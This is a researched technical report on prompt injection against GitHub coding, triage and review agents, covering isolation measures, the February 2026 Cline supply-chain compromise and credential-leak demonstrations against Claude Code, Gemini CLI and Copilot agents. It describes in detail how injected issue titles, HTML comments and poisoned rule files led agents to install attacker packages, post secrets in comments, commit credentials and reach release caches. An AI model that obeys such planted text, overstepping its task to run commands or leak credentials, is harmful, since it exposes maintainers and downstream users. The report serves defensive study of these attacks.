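# Isolating untrusted text from AI agents that can commit code

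## How outsiders' text reaches an agent that can change a repository

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run commands or call other services. The harness is the ordinary software that loads the model's context and carries out its tool calls. Software projects use such agents for upkeep as well as programming. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) distinguishes four classes of agent on GitHub, the most popular site for hosting code. Triage agents label newly filed reports and look for duplicates. Review agents comment on proposed changes and may approve them. CI agents (for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code) work inside an automated job with a command line. Coding agents, in the narrower sense, write the changes themselves.

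Agents of all four classes read text by people outside the project, and they commonly hold a credential for the project. An outsider can put instructions in that text, and if the model follows them as if they came from its operator, the outsider has carried out a prompt injection. Untrusted text here means anything in an agent's context written by someone without authority over the project. Prompt isolation is any measure that keeps such text out of the context or keeps it from determining the agent's consequential actions. Some agents can only add labels or post comments, while others can change the code, and it is not obvious how much stricter isolation must be for agents that can change the code.

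### One issue, from posting to action

A repository is a project's folder together with the history of every file in it. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people with write access can change it directly. Anyone can also open an issue, which GitHub defines as a suggested improvement, a task or a question about the project. Each issue has its own discussion thread.

When a stranger opens an issue on GitHub, that event can start a workflow, an automated job that the maintainers have defined in a file in the repository. GitHub gives labelling new issues as an example use. When the job begins, GitHub creates a token for it, a credential that works only on this repository and expires when the job ends. On GitHub's own machines, the token lasts six hours at most. The maintainers choose what the token allows. They can also give the workflow secrets, which are stored credentials such as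 the key for a paid language model service or the key used to publish the finished software.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe a simplified workflow from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a model labels issues. One job, which any GitHub user can start, copies the issue's title and body into the agent's prompt, between two lines of the maintainers' instructions. The job outputs the agent's final message, and another job applies the labels in that message to the issue. A stranger's text can therefore steer the agent's use of its tools, which Wang and colleagues call Prompt-to-Agent. It can also have an effect after the agent has finished, when an ordinary script acts on the agent's answer, which they call Prompt-to-Script.

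A wrong label is a mild result, but a maintainer who agrees that the crash needs fixing may assign the same issue to a coding agent. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes how GitHub's Copilot agent handles such an assignment. The agent works on a branch, a parallel version of the files that leaves the main version unchanged. It saves its work there as commits, each of which records a change to one or more files, and then opens a pull request, a request that the maintainers accept the changes. If they agree, they merge the changes into the main version. Many projects protect their main branch so that nobody can merge into it until the required tests pass or a reviewer approves.

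A human contributor without write access takes the same path, except that they first make a fork, a personal copy of the repository under their own account. They change that copy at will and send the pull request from there.

### Why forks get weaker credentials

Projects want to test a pull request's code before they merge it, which means running it. GitHub's standard trigger for this, the `pull_request` event, also takes the workflow file from the proposed change, so a stranger who opens a pull request from a fork controls both the job's definition and the code under test. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that such a job therefore gets a read-only token and no other secrets, so the stranger's code can run but the job gives it no write access to the project. GitHub may also hold the job until a maintainer approves the run.

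A job with a read-only token cannot do simple chores such as labeling a pull request or commenting on it. GitHub (2021) acknowledged this when it presented another trigger, `pull_request_target`, which takes the workflow from the project's default branch. Because only the project's code runs, GitHub gives the job access to secrets and a token that can write to the repository.

The arrangement breaks when a maintainer configures the privileged job to fetch the fork's code and run it. The attacker then only has to put commands in the fork's build script or tests, and they will run with the project's credentials. Security people call this a "pwn request", and GitHub attributes several supply-chain compromises to it. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed its standard step for fetching code to refuse the common forms of this mistake. It also said it would block `pull_request_target` by default from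 2 December 2026 in public repositories without their own policy.

All of these protections concern the execution of a stranger's code. GitHub advises maintainers who must fetch a fork's code in a privileged job to inspect it only as data and never execute it. That advice is sound for a conventional script but much harder to follow with a language model, which may act on the contents of a file it only reads. An issue can also steer a privileged agent, even though it has no code to execute.

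### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. The harness builds the sequence by joining the operator's instructions, the issue, the files the agent has opened and the output of its tools. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that the model does not distinguish instructions from data in this sequence and only predicts the next token.

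He compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent that by sending the visitor's input as a separate parameter, which the database engine cannot interpret as a command. Today's models have no equivalent protection for their prompts. Developers can put delimiters around the untrusted part or label it with a role such as "user" or "tool", but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these as useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary.

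*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why labels are a weak defense. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect which tag surrounded a passage. The probes showed that a role tag and the writing style typical of that role have similar effects on the model's internal state, and that the style overrides the tag when the two conflict. So if a stranger's paragraph sounds like the operator, the model treats it to some degree as the operator's, whatever tag the harness has put on it.

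Researchers disagree about whether this can be fixed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space with no enforced separation between them. The proof applies only under that condition, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks could become. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tries to remove the condition by training two small open models, of four and seven billion parameters, to take the system prompt, the user's input and the model's own response as separate streams. Attacks on these models succeeded less often on nearly every benchmark than attacks on single-stream versions trained on the same data, although the models had not been trained to resist them. Some attacks still succeeded, and these are small experimental models,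 so a project that deploys an agent today should probably assume that some injections will get through.

### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called the wider problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no access to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

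Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. He also remarked that the code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The same can happen to an agent. A prompt and a model that are tolerable in a labelling job may become dangerous when a maintainer gives the job's token more permissions, even if the prompt stays the same.

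His remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. To get debugging output in a file, a user hands the compiler a capability for that file. The trick fails because a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over.

On GitHub, the stranger who writes an issue corresponds to the user, and the maintainers' agent corresponds to the compiler. A model cannot reliably indicate on whose behalf it makes a given tool call, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects the risk to remain. He recommends using ordinary, deterministic software to constrain what the system can do. He also repeats a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

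Taken literally, this rule is demanding. An agent that has read a stranger's issue could do only what the stranger could already do, such as post a comment or propose a change from a fork, and could not push a commit to the project. The rule also gives a rough measure of how much isolation an agent needs, which is the gap between what the agent can do and what the person who wrote its least trusted text can do. That gap is small for a bot that can only comment and large for an agent with write access.

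### Where the text comes in

Issues are the most visible route into an agent's context, and there are several others.

| Route | Who can write it | How the agent comes to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue titles and bodies | Anyone with a GitHub account | The workflow copies them into the prompt, or the agent fetches the issue |
| Pull requests, with their descriptions and changed files | Anyone, from a fork | A review agent reads them as its task |
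| Comments and reviews | Anyone who can see a public repository | The agent reads the thread, or the comment itself starts the agent |
| Source files and READMEs | Anyone whose change the maintainers have merged | The agent opens them while it works |
| Configuration, rule and skill files | The same contributors, and the author of a pull request if the agent works on that version of the files | The harness loads them as instructions, often automatically |
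| Tool output | Whoever controls the program, test or web page that produced it | The harness adds it to the context after the tool call |
| Dependencies (other projects' code that this project uses) | Their maintainers, or an intruder | The agent reads their documentation or runs their code |

GitHub's pages leave out HTML comments, which are notes in a text that browsers do not display, but most agents receive the raw text with the comments included. Nakibly and Babo point out that a maintainer and the maintainer's agent can therefore read different text in the same issue. They also note that an attack in an issue hurts the project, while an attack in a README hurts visitors, because the project's maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it.

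Tool output is easy to overlook because the agent asked for it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to repair failing tests. Someone has tampered with a test file so that the tests print an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and the source code needs the new one. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can forge logins once the agent commits it. The edit doesn't look suspicious because it changes an ordinary source file, as the task required.

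In a session that a developer starts, Bouras and colleagues trust the developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings, and distrust everything that comes from the repository or from running a command. They therefore distrust configuration files such as AGENTS.md, even though the harness loads them as project instructions. GitInject, a framework for attacking live workflows, also covers attacks through configuration files. *CARI* (2026) adds the descriptions of outside tools that a model receives, which attackers can also poison. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let text in project files, including the documentation of dependencies, cause the agent to run arbitrary commands during routine work.

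### Four kinds of prompt isolation

The simplest measure is to keep outsiders' text out of the agent's context, so that it cannot inject anything. A workflow can refuse to start unless the person who triggered it has write access, or it can give the agent an issue's number and category without the body. This makes the agent less useful, because a triage agent that may not read strangers' issues has almost nothing to triage. Exclusion through human approval also has a timing problem. When adnanthekhan examined the Copilot agent in 2025, an attacker could post a harmless issue, wait for a maintainer to assign it, and rewrite it in the seconds before the agent read it. GitHub closed the gap that July, but any approval step must apply to the exact version of the text that the agent receives.

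Filtering lets outsiders' text through but removes the suspect parts. It works best when software can recognise those parts by their form. Nakibly and Babo took the hidden attacks they had found on GitHub and replayed them offline against five models. No model complied once they had stripped the HTML comments. That is a good result for a simple measure, but an attacker who knows about it can put the same words in visible text. Filtering by malicious meaning is harder. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases in particular, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

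A project can instead leave the text in place and give it less authority, either by marking it with delimiters and role labels or by training the model to rank its operator's instructions above anything else it reads. The agent still sees the whole issue and keeps all its tools. However, these measures depend on the model correctly distinguishing its operator's instructions from other text every time, and the finding that style can override role tags is a reason to doubt that it will.

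The remaining approach separates the agent that reads untrusted text from the program that writes to the repository. The agent has no sensitive credentials, and the program never treats the untrusted text as instructions. GitHub's Agentic Workflows product follows this approach. Its agent has read-only permissions by default, and separate jobs perform the writes through what GitHub calls safe outputs.

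Separating the job that reads from the job that acts does not guarantee safety. The Codex labelling workflow also separates them, but Wang and colleagues count it as vulnerable because the acting job takes the agent's answer as input, and an outsider may have shaped that answer. The protection depends on what the acting job accepts. If it accepts only labels from a fixed list, the worst outcome is a wrong label, but if it accepts patches to the source code, it needs a way to judge them, which is a far harder check to write.

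### What a commit can do that a comment cannot

GitHub has separate permissions for commenting on issues and for changing a repository's contents. They look similar in a settings file but allow very different kinds of harm. `issues: write` lets a job comment on an issue, while `contents: write` covers the contents of the repository and lets a job create a release.

An agent that holds a secret and can post public comments can publish the secret, and a false comment from the project's own bot may mislead people. But a comment has no effect until somebody reads it, whereas committed code runs in the project's test and build jobs and on the laptops of developers who fetch the latest version. GitHub reduces this risk slightly. To stop workflows from triggering themselves in a loop, it does not start another workflow when a job pushes a commit with its automatic token. However, the altered file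 stays in the repository, and the next event from another source can run it. The rule also covers only that token, so an agent with some other credential may escape it.

Review before merging does not fully contain the danger either, because GitHub trusts a branch inside the repository more than a fork. The Copilot agent pushed its work to such branches. In adnanthekhan's demonstration, an outsider's issue induced the agent to commit a new workflow to its branch. GitHub required a maintainer's approval for workflow runs that Copilot triggered, but not for runs of a Copilot-written workflow that somebody else triggered. The outsider could therefore start the workflow by opening a pull request against the agent's branch, and the job would have had the repository's secrets and a write token before anyone merged anything. GitHub fixed the trigger in May 2025. It had long treated Dependabot, its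 automatic dependency updater, more cautiously, with a read-only token and a separate store of secrets.

Once a change enters a release, it reaches people who have never looked at the repository. An agent can affect a release even without the formal right to commit. In the Cline compromise of February 2026, an injection in an issue reached the release workflow through a shared cache. An agent's effective permissions include everything it can change through its tools, credentials and shared infrastructure, and they can be wider than its settings suggest.

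A commit can also contain instructions for later agents. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack in which someone alters a rule file, which tells coding agents how to write code for the project. An agent that later needs a certain software package then imports the attacker's package instead. Comments can influence later agents too. Nakibly and Babo found projects whose agents coordinate through hidden markers in comment threads, which any commenter could imitate. But a comment reaches only the agents that read its thread, and a well-designed harness will at least label it as someone else's text. The harness loads a committed rule file as the project's own instructions in every later session that uses it, until a person notices and removes the change.

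## The Cline compromise of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Developers install it as a code editor extension from the VS Code Marketplace or OpenVSX, or as a command-line program from npm, the JavaScript package registry. On 17 February 2026, someone outside the project used a stolen npm token to publish cline@2.3.0, a version of the command-line program that also installed a second AI agent on the user's computer. The theft very probably started with an agent whose job was to sort issues.

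### What the triage agent could reach

Cline's maintainers added that agent on 21 December 2025 to give new issues a first response. It ran Claude through Anthropic's ready-made action for GitHub workflows, which the maintainers had configured so that any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. The agent could read, write and search files, fetch web pages, and run any shell command on the machine that ran the workflow. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the setup. Adnan Khan also demonstrated the Copilot attack in 2025, under the name adnanthekhan.

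The workflow's token had modest permissions, and anyone who looked only at those would have taken the workflow for a bot that comments on issues. Rizwan (2026) writes in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Apart from the token, the only secret it held was its API key for Claude.

Cline's workflow, like the Codex workflow, copied each issue's title into the prompt. Khan wrote titles that told the agent to install a piece of software before continuing its task. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in all his attempts, though he doesn't say how many he made. He ran these tests with his own API key on a mirror, a separate copy of the repository. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces his later statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's repository.

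The agent's shell access made this problem much worse. Software packages can include scripts that run during installation, before the model can inspect them. Once the agent had installed the package, ordinary code was running inside the job, so the attacker no longer had to manipulate a model.

That code still had only a weak token, but it could write to the build cache. A build cache stores files a workflow would otherwise have to download or rebuild on every run, such as the packages a project depends on. At the time, every GitHub workflow that ran on a repository's default branch could read and write the same cache, even if its definition never mentioned caching. A job with hardly any permissions could therefore leave files there for a more privileged job to load and run.

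GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. However, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a cache grows beyond ten gigabytes. Since 20 November 2025 it had done this immediately instead of once a day. An attacker could therefore overfill the cache, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entries and store altered ones in their place within one run of the triage job. Khan had already published a tool that automates the technique.

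Every night at about 2:00 UTC, another workflow built and published a preview version of Cline. It restored its dependencies from the shared cache and held the publishing credentials for npm and both marketplaces. Anyone who stole those credentials could publish to all of Cline's users, even though the workflow for production releases did not use the cache. The two marketplaces issue credentials per publisher, and the same publisher account owned the preview and production extensions. On npm, the credential covered a single package, and Cline released both versions under that package's name.

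The triage agent in effect had permission to publish releases, even though it could not change the source code. Nobody at Cline had decided to give it this power. It resulted from the combination of a shell, a cache and a set of credentials, which different files configured for different purposes.

### Disclosure and theft

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's reporting system and by email. He followed up with a Cline developer on 8 January, with the company's chief executive on 18 January and by email again on 7 February. The only response he received was a ticket number that appeared to be automated. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour.

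Accounts differ on whether the attacker acted before or after Khan's disclosure. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found evidence of an earlier attack in a public archive of GitHub events. An unknown account had opened an issue in Cline's repository on 28 January, twelve days before the disclosure, with a title that closely followed one of Khan's tests. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test mirror had been public, so anyone who followed his activity on GitHub could have read the test issues he posted there on 2 January.

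Two other pieces of evidence support the earlier date. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release runs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a trace of his own tool. On 10 February, the day after he published, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline.

The timing of the repair also makes a later theft unlikely. On 9 February Cline deleted the triage workflow and stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache. Anyone who first learned of the flaw from Khan's article would have had about half an hour to attack the triage agent, and would then have needed a nightly run to restore the altered files before Cline blocked its access to the cache. The thief used one of the credentials after public disclosure but almost certainly stole them before it, so Snyk's figure of eight days is correct for the release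 but misleading for the break-in.

It is less clear who did it. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but does not claim to have shown that the attacker used it. A draft forensic report in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of Bargury's investigation, left open whether the author of the hostile issue also published cline@2.3.0. Bargury's published version attributes both acts to the same account with high confidence. He thinks the account's owner was a bug hunter, because the account had also attacked a test repository where the software company New Relic invites such attempts, and because the altered package did so little. This is plausible, but the evidence connecting the account to the npm release is circumstantial.

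### Why the stolen token still worked

Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February. It replaced those for the two marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that the team checked npm's management page for the organisation, which did not list the exposed token and so showed no active tokens. Khan forwarded the anonymous email to Cline, and on 11 February the company told him that it had revoked every old credential and found no unauthorised releases, but the exposed token kept working for six more days.

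npm's "trusted publishing" lets a designated GitHub workflow prove its identity with a short-lived credential, so a project does not need to store a permanent token. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, inferred from the package's metadata that Cline had enabled this method but still allowed publishing with a permanent token. Disabling token publishing would have made such a token useless. Cline had also told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that requirement applied to a GitHub workflow, so anyone with the token could bypass it by uploading directly to npm.

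The unauthorised version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added installation step, which fetched OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. It came from an ordinary user account instead of the GitHub workflow Cline had used for earlier releases, and it lacked the usual signed record of its origin. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it went up.

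Cline then revoked the correct token and moved all npm publishing to short-lived credentials. Its procedure for replacing credentials now includes testing whether the old one has stopped working. Rizwan writes that Cline compared the releases from the whole period with its source code and release records, and found no other unauthorised version and no unauthorised commit.

### How many installations, and how bad

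Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads of cline@2.3.0. The headline of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* equates downloads with compromised machines, which the figure does not support, because build servers download the same package repeatedly and some users block installation scripts. The AI Incident Database cites around 90,000 weekly downloads for Cline's npm package, or roughly 4,300 in an average eight hours, so 4,000 is about what one would expect from normal traffic, including automated traffic. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Microsoft's threat researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Nobody has published a count of the affected computers.

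The advisory rates the severity as low, while OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists the same release as malware. Bargury objects to the low rating and considers the breach extremely serious. Likhith also considers it serious, because OpenClaw runs a permanent background service that could give an attacker lasting access. However, Plate found that the altered package neither installed nor started this service, and he compares the attack to a prank. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the altered package fetched the latest version in mid-February. The evidence so far better supports Plate's judgement of the actual harm.

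The access behind the release was far more serious than the harm. Khan notes that Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and that editor extensions run with their user's full permissions and often update automatically. If the attacker obtained all three credentials during the suspicious nightly runs, they could have sent any code to those editors for about a week before Cline replaced the marketplace credentials. A project deciding how to isolate its own agent should plan for what the attacker could have installed, since the low rating describes only what they chose to install.

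### Where the chain could have broken

Each link had its own remedy, and the remedies differ a good deal in what they cost.

| Link | Measure that breaks it | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Run it only for people with write access | Strangers' issues stay unsorted |
| The issue title entered the prompt | Keep all of the issue's text away from the agent | The agent has almost nothing to sort by |
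| The agent had a shell | Remove the shell and the tools that write files | An injection can still cause a wrong label or a misleading comment |
| The triage and release workflows shared a cache | Build releases without a cache, or stop untrusted jobs from writing to it | Builds take longer |
| Nightly credentials had production rights | Give nightly versions their own package names, publisher and credentials | Users of nightly versions remain exposed |
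| A permanent npm token existed | Accept only short-lived credentials from the release workflow | An intruder inside that workflow could probably still publish while it runs |

Snyk advises projects never to copy user-controlled text directly into an agent's prompt. That would have stopped the attack in the form Khan and the unknown account used, but probably not for long. The agent's task was to analyse the issue, so it would presumably have fetched the body with its own tools, and an attacker could have put the same request there. Only withholding the entire issue from the agent reliably prevents this.

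Removing the agent's shell access looks like the best tradeoff. Khan recommends limiting a triage agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs, and sorting issues rarely requires more. A project could go further and let the agent only propose a label, which a separate job would apply. In either case, even if a hostile issue title completely misled the model, it would have no means of running the attacker's code.

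The cache needed a fix from GitHub itself, since few maintainers would guess that a workflow that never mentions caching can write to the release workflow's cache. On 26 June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs can no longer write to the default branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger them. A stranger could trigger Cline's triage job by opening an issue, so the direct path from that job to the nightly release would now be closed. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* warns that some exposure remains, for instance on self-hosted GitHub and in projects where an outsider can influence a trusted workflow that still writes to the cache. Khan's advice to build releases without a cache covers those cases too, but adds a few minutes to each build.

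Narrower credentials would have been the last defense to take effect, after the attacker was already inside the nightly workflow. They would not have prevented a break-in, but they would have limited its effects to people who had chosen to run preview versions. If the credentials had been short-lived, the thief could not have kept one for two weeks and used it after Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow.

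### Ordinary misconfiguration or an AI problem

Many security engineers would say that the AI was incidental to this compromise. A post on DEV Community, also titled *Clinejection*, attributes the compromise to a single misconfigured GitHub action, and The Hacker News likewise describes a misconfiguration that gave Claude excessive permissions. This view has considerable merit. Every step after shell access was conventional, and attackers had done similar things without a language model. Snyk compares the case to the Ultralytics attack of December 2024, in which a misused `pull_request_target` trigger let intruders publish malicious Python packages. trackr.live describes an attack that began with an ordinary pull request from a fork and reached a release workflow through a shared cache. GitHub's announcement of the cache change mentions script injection and "pwn requests" but not agents.

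Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the action's documentation as of November 2025, also warned that the setting that opens the agent to everyone is a significant risk. It recommended the setting only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as an issue-labelling workflow that can write only to issues.

Cline's workflow was close to that example, since its token could write to issues and otherwise only read. A maintainer who checked the token against the documentation could have concluded in good faith that the workflow was acceptable, because the example covered the token's permissions, while the danger came from the shell and the cache. Tenki, a vendor of code-review software, reports that Anthropic's sample triage workflow used the same open setting and that other projects copied it. GitHub (2026) concedes in its security roadmap that too many weaknesses of this kind are easy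 to introduce and hard to detect. The term "misconfiguration" is accurate, but it suggests more carelessness than the case supports.

The agent also changed the first link in a way that configuration alone does not explain. A conventional labelling script can treat a hostile title as data, but a model offers no such guarantee, as David C's comparison with SQL injection showed. The usual error is a workflow that fetches a stranger's code and runs it. Cline's workflow had no such step, but the agent did this itself in response to one sentence. Rizwan acknowledges that giving a shell to a model that processes untrusted input amounts to giving one to every GitHub user. A conventional triage script would not have needed a shell.

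A better model might have refused, but relying on refusal is a weak way to protect a release process. In later live tests, *GitInject* (2026) found that attempts to steal a workflow's token through issue text failed against three Claude models. But Khan's request to install a package looked much more innocent, because developers and their agents do that routinely. In June, Microsoft (2026) found that the same Anthropic action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content, so the problem was not limited to Cline's settings.

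The misconfiguration view is therefore right about most of the repairs, but wrong if it implies that agents need no special treatment. If a conventional script had replaced the agent, the shared cache and overprivileged credentials would still have been dangerous, but an issue title would not have been enough to reach them. Repairing the cache and credentials while keeping the agent would have prevented a stranger from publishing a release by this route, but not from running code in the triage job and taking the API key. This agent had no permission to commit, so a risk-based rule that required strict isolation only for agents with `contents: write` would not have applied to it.

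## Credential theft from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents

The attack on Cline had to pass through a shared cache and a nightly release before it reached a valuable credential. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes a much shorter route, in which an outsider asks for the credential in text the agent reads, and the agent posts the credential on GitHub. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the pattern in an Anthropic product, then tested it on Google and GitHub products with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The title plays on "command and control", the security term for the channel through which an intruder sends orders to a captured machine and collects the results. Intruders usually run a server for this, but here GitHub carried both.

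### The three demonstrations

Guan targeted three agents: Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which lets the Gemini model take part in a project's issue threads; and GitHub's Copilot agent.

| Agent | Outsider's text | What the agent could reach | What leaked, and where | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | A shell without restrictions, and all the job's credentials | The Anthropic API key and the repository token, in a comment on the pull request and in the job's log | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation and paid $100 |
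| Gemini CLI Action | The title, body and comments of an issue | The Gemini API key, and the means to post on issues | The API key, in a public comment | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
| Copilot agent | An HTML comment in the body of an issue | A shell, the job's credentials, and the means to push commits | Four credentials, among them the repository token and a personal access token, in a file committed to a pull request | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |

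A thief who steals an API key can run a model at the project's expense until somebody replaces the key. A stolen repository token may let the thief change the project, but GitHub's automatic token works only while the job is running.

Because GitHub withholds secrets from fork pull requests, an outsider can carry out the Claude attack only where the maintainers use a trigger such as `pull_request_target`. Guan acknowledges this and says such repositories exist. GitHub does not apply this restriction to issues, so the Gemini attack is easier to carry out against an ordinary project.

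In the Copilot case a maintainer had to assign the issue first, but the maintainer saw only a request for some routine debugging.

Guan's demonstrations establish that these attacks can work but not how often they do, a question that *GitInject* later took up with live tests.

Guan got credentials out of the Copilot agent despite three protections GitHub had put in place against this kind of theft, all of which operate at run time, outside the model. Environment filtering is supposed to remove sensitive values before the agent's commands can read them. Secret scanning checks a commit for credentials before the agent pushes it. A network firewall blocks connections to any destination not on an approved list.

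GitHub first told him it could not reproduce the problem, which it said posed no significant risk. He replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had designed the filtering to prevent this exposure. GitHub then called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further, but did not announce a fix.

### Comments and commits as outgoing channels

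In all three demonstrations, the agent leaked the credential through the same channel it used for its normal work. A review agent, which comments on pull requests, exposed the key in a comment, and a coding agent, which commits files, exposed credentials in a file. The attacker only had to read a public page. The danger is mostly to public projects, because an outsider could not post the request or see the answer in a private repository.

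This seriously limits network firewalls. A firewall like Copilot's allows or blocks traffic by destination, and an agent that opens pull requests must be able to reach GitHub. Changing the list of approved destinations can't solve the problem, because the attacker uses GitHub too.

A firewall is still worth having because it stops the agent from sending data straight to a stranger's server and limits stolen data to places the maintainers can inspect, though they may not look there. Guan points out that the key in the Claude demonstration also appeared in the job's log, which maintainers seldom open and an attacker can check without leaving a trace in the conversation.

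For theft, then, permission to comment is as dangerous as permission to commit.

Projects can limit how much an agent leaks by restricting what it may write. Free text can hold a whole credential, but an agent that can only choose one of sixteen labels leaks at most four bits per run. A random key of forty letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker would need about sixty runs to extract it. This would not work for the repository token, which GitHub replaces for every job, but it might work for an API key that stays the same for months. A project can avoid the problem altogether by keeping secrets out of the agent's environment, as GitHub tries to do with its Agentic Workflows.

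### An app that passed as a trusted user

Guan's attacks used agents that read strangers' text as part of their job. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) shows a flaw in a restriction that many projects would rely on for safety, which is to let only trusted people start the agent. RyotaK, of GMO Flatt Security, examined Claude Code Action, the general-purpose action that Cline had used for its triage.

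By default, the action runs only for users with write access to the repository. Its check exempted GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts, apparently on the assumption that the project's administrators had installed them. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue in any public repository without being installed there, so a stranger's app passed the check. Only one of the action's two modes also verified that a human had triggered it.

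Anthropic's default workflow gives the job only read access to the code, but it also lets the job prove its identity to an Anthropic server, which returns a token with write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. If an injection made the agent reveal the credentials for that exchange, the attacker could get the token themselves. RyotaK made a test commit this way. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the action and reached every project that used it.

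RyotaK also examined Anthropic's sample triage workflow, which had the same open setting as Cline's. Its token had the `issues: write` permission, which also allows editing other people's issues. An attacker who had stolen the token could wait for a maintainer to mention Claude in an issue, then change the text before a second, more powerful agent read it. That agent would treat the altered text as the maintainer's. The attacker would have little time, since the token expires when the triage job ends. The possibility still matters for any scheme that rates agents one by one, because permission to edit issues can let an attacker write the prompt of a stronger agent in the same repository.

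Anthropic repaired the faulty check within four days of RyotaK's report of 12 January 2026, by refusing apps by default. The problems with open triage workflows took much longer. RyotaK reported them on 17 January, a month before the unauthorised Cline release, and records several rounds of repairs and new bypasses between February and April. Among other changes, Anthropic:

- turned off the public summary of each run, where an outsider could read leaked data
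- limited what the agent could pass to GitHub's command-line program
- removed credentials from the environment of the agent's commands
- made the action ignore issues and comments that someone had edited after the trigger.

Version 1.0.94 includes the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. He still advises projects not to open the action to everyone. By June he had reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

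### Flaws in the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories with their default configurations, so the vendors could not blame the results on bad configuration by the user, as they can with many such reports. He presented the full results in August at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, all three products had the same kind of fault. One component marked something as safe, and a later component used it with more authority than the original decision had allowed for.

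OpenAI's Codex workflow ran the agent twice in the same working folder, with more privileges on the second run. An attacker's text could make the agent write instructions into AGENTS.md during the first run, and the harness loaded that file as trusted instructions for the second. The attack worked without anyone merging the file. OpenAI has since split the workflow into isolated jobs. It also now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026*. Two agents with different permissions are therefore not isolated if the less privileged one can write files that the more privileged one loads.

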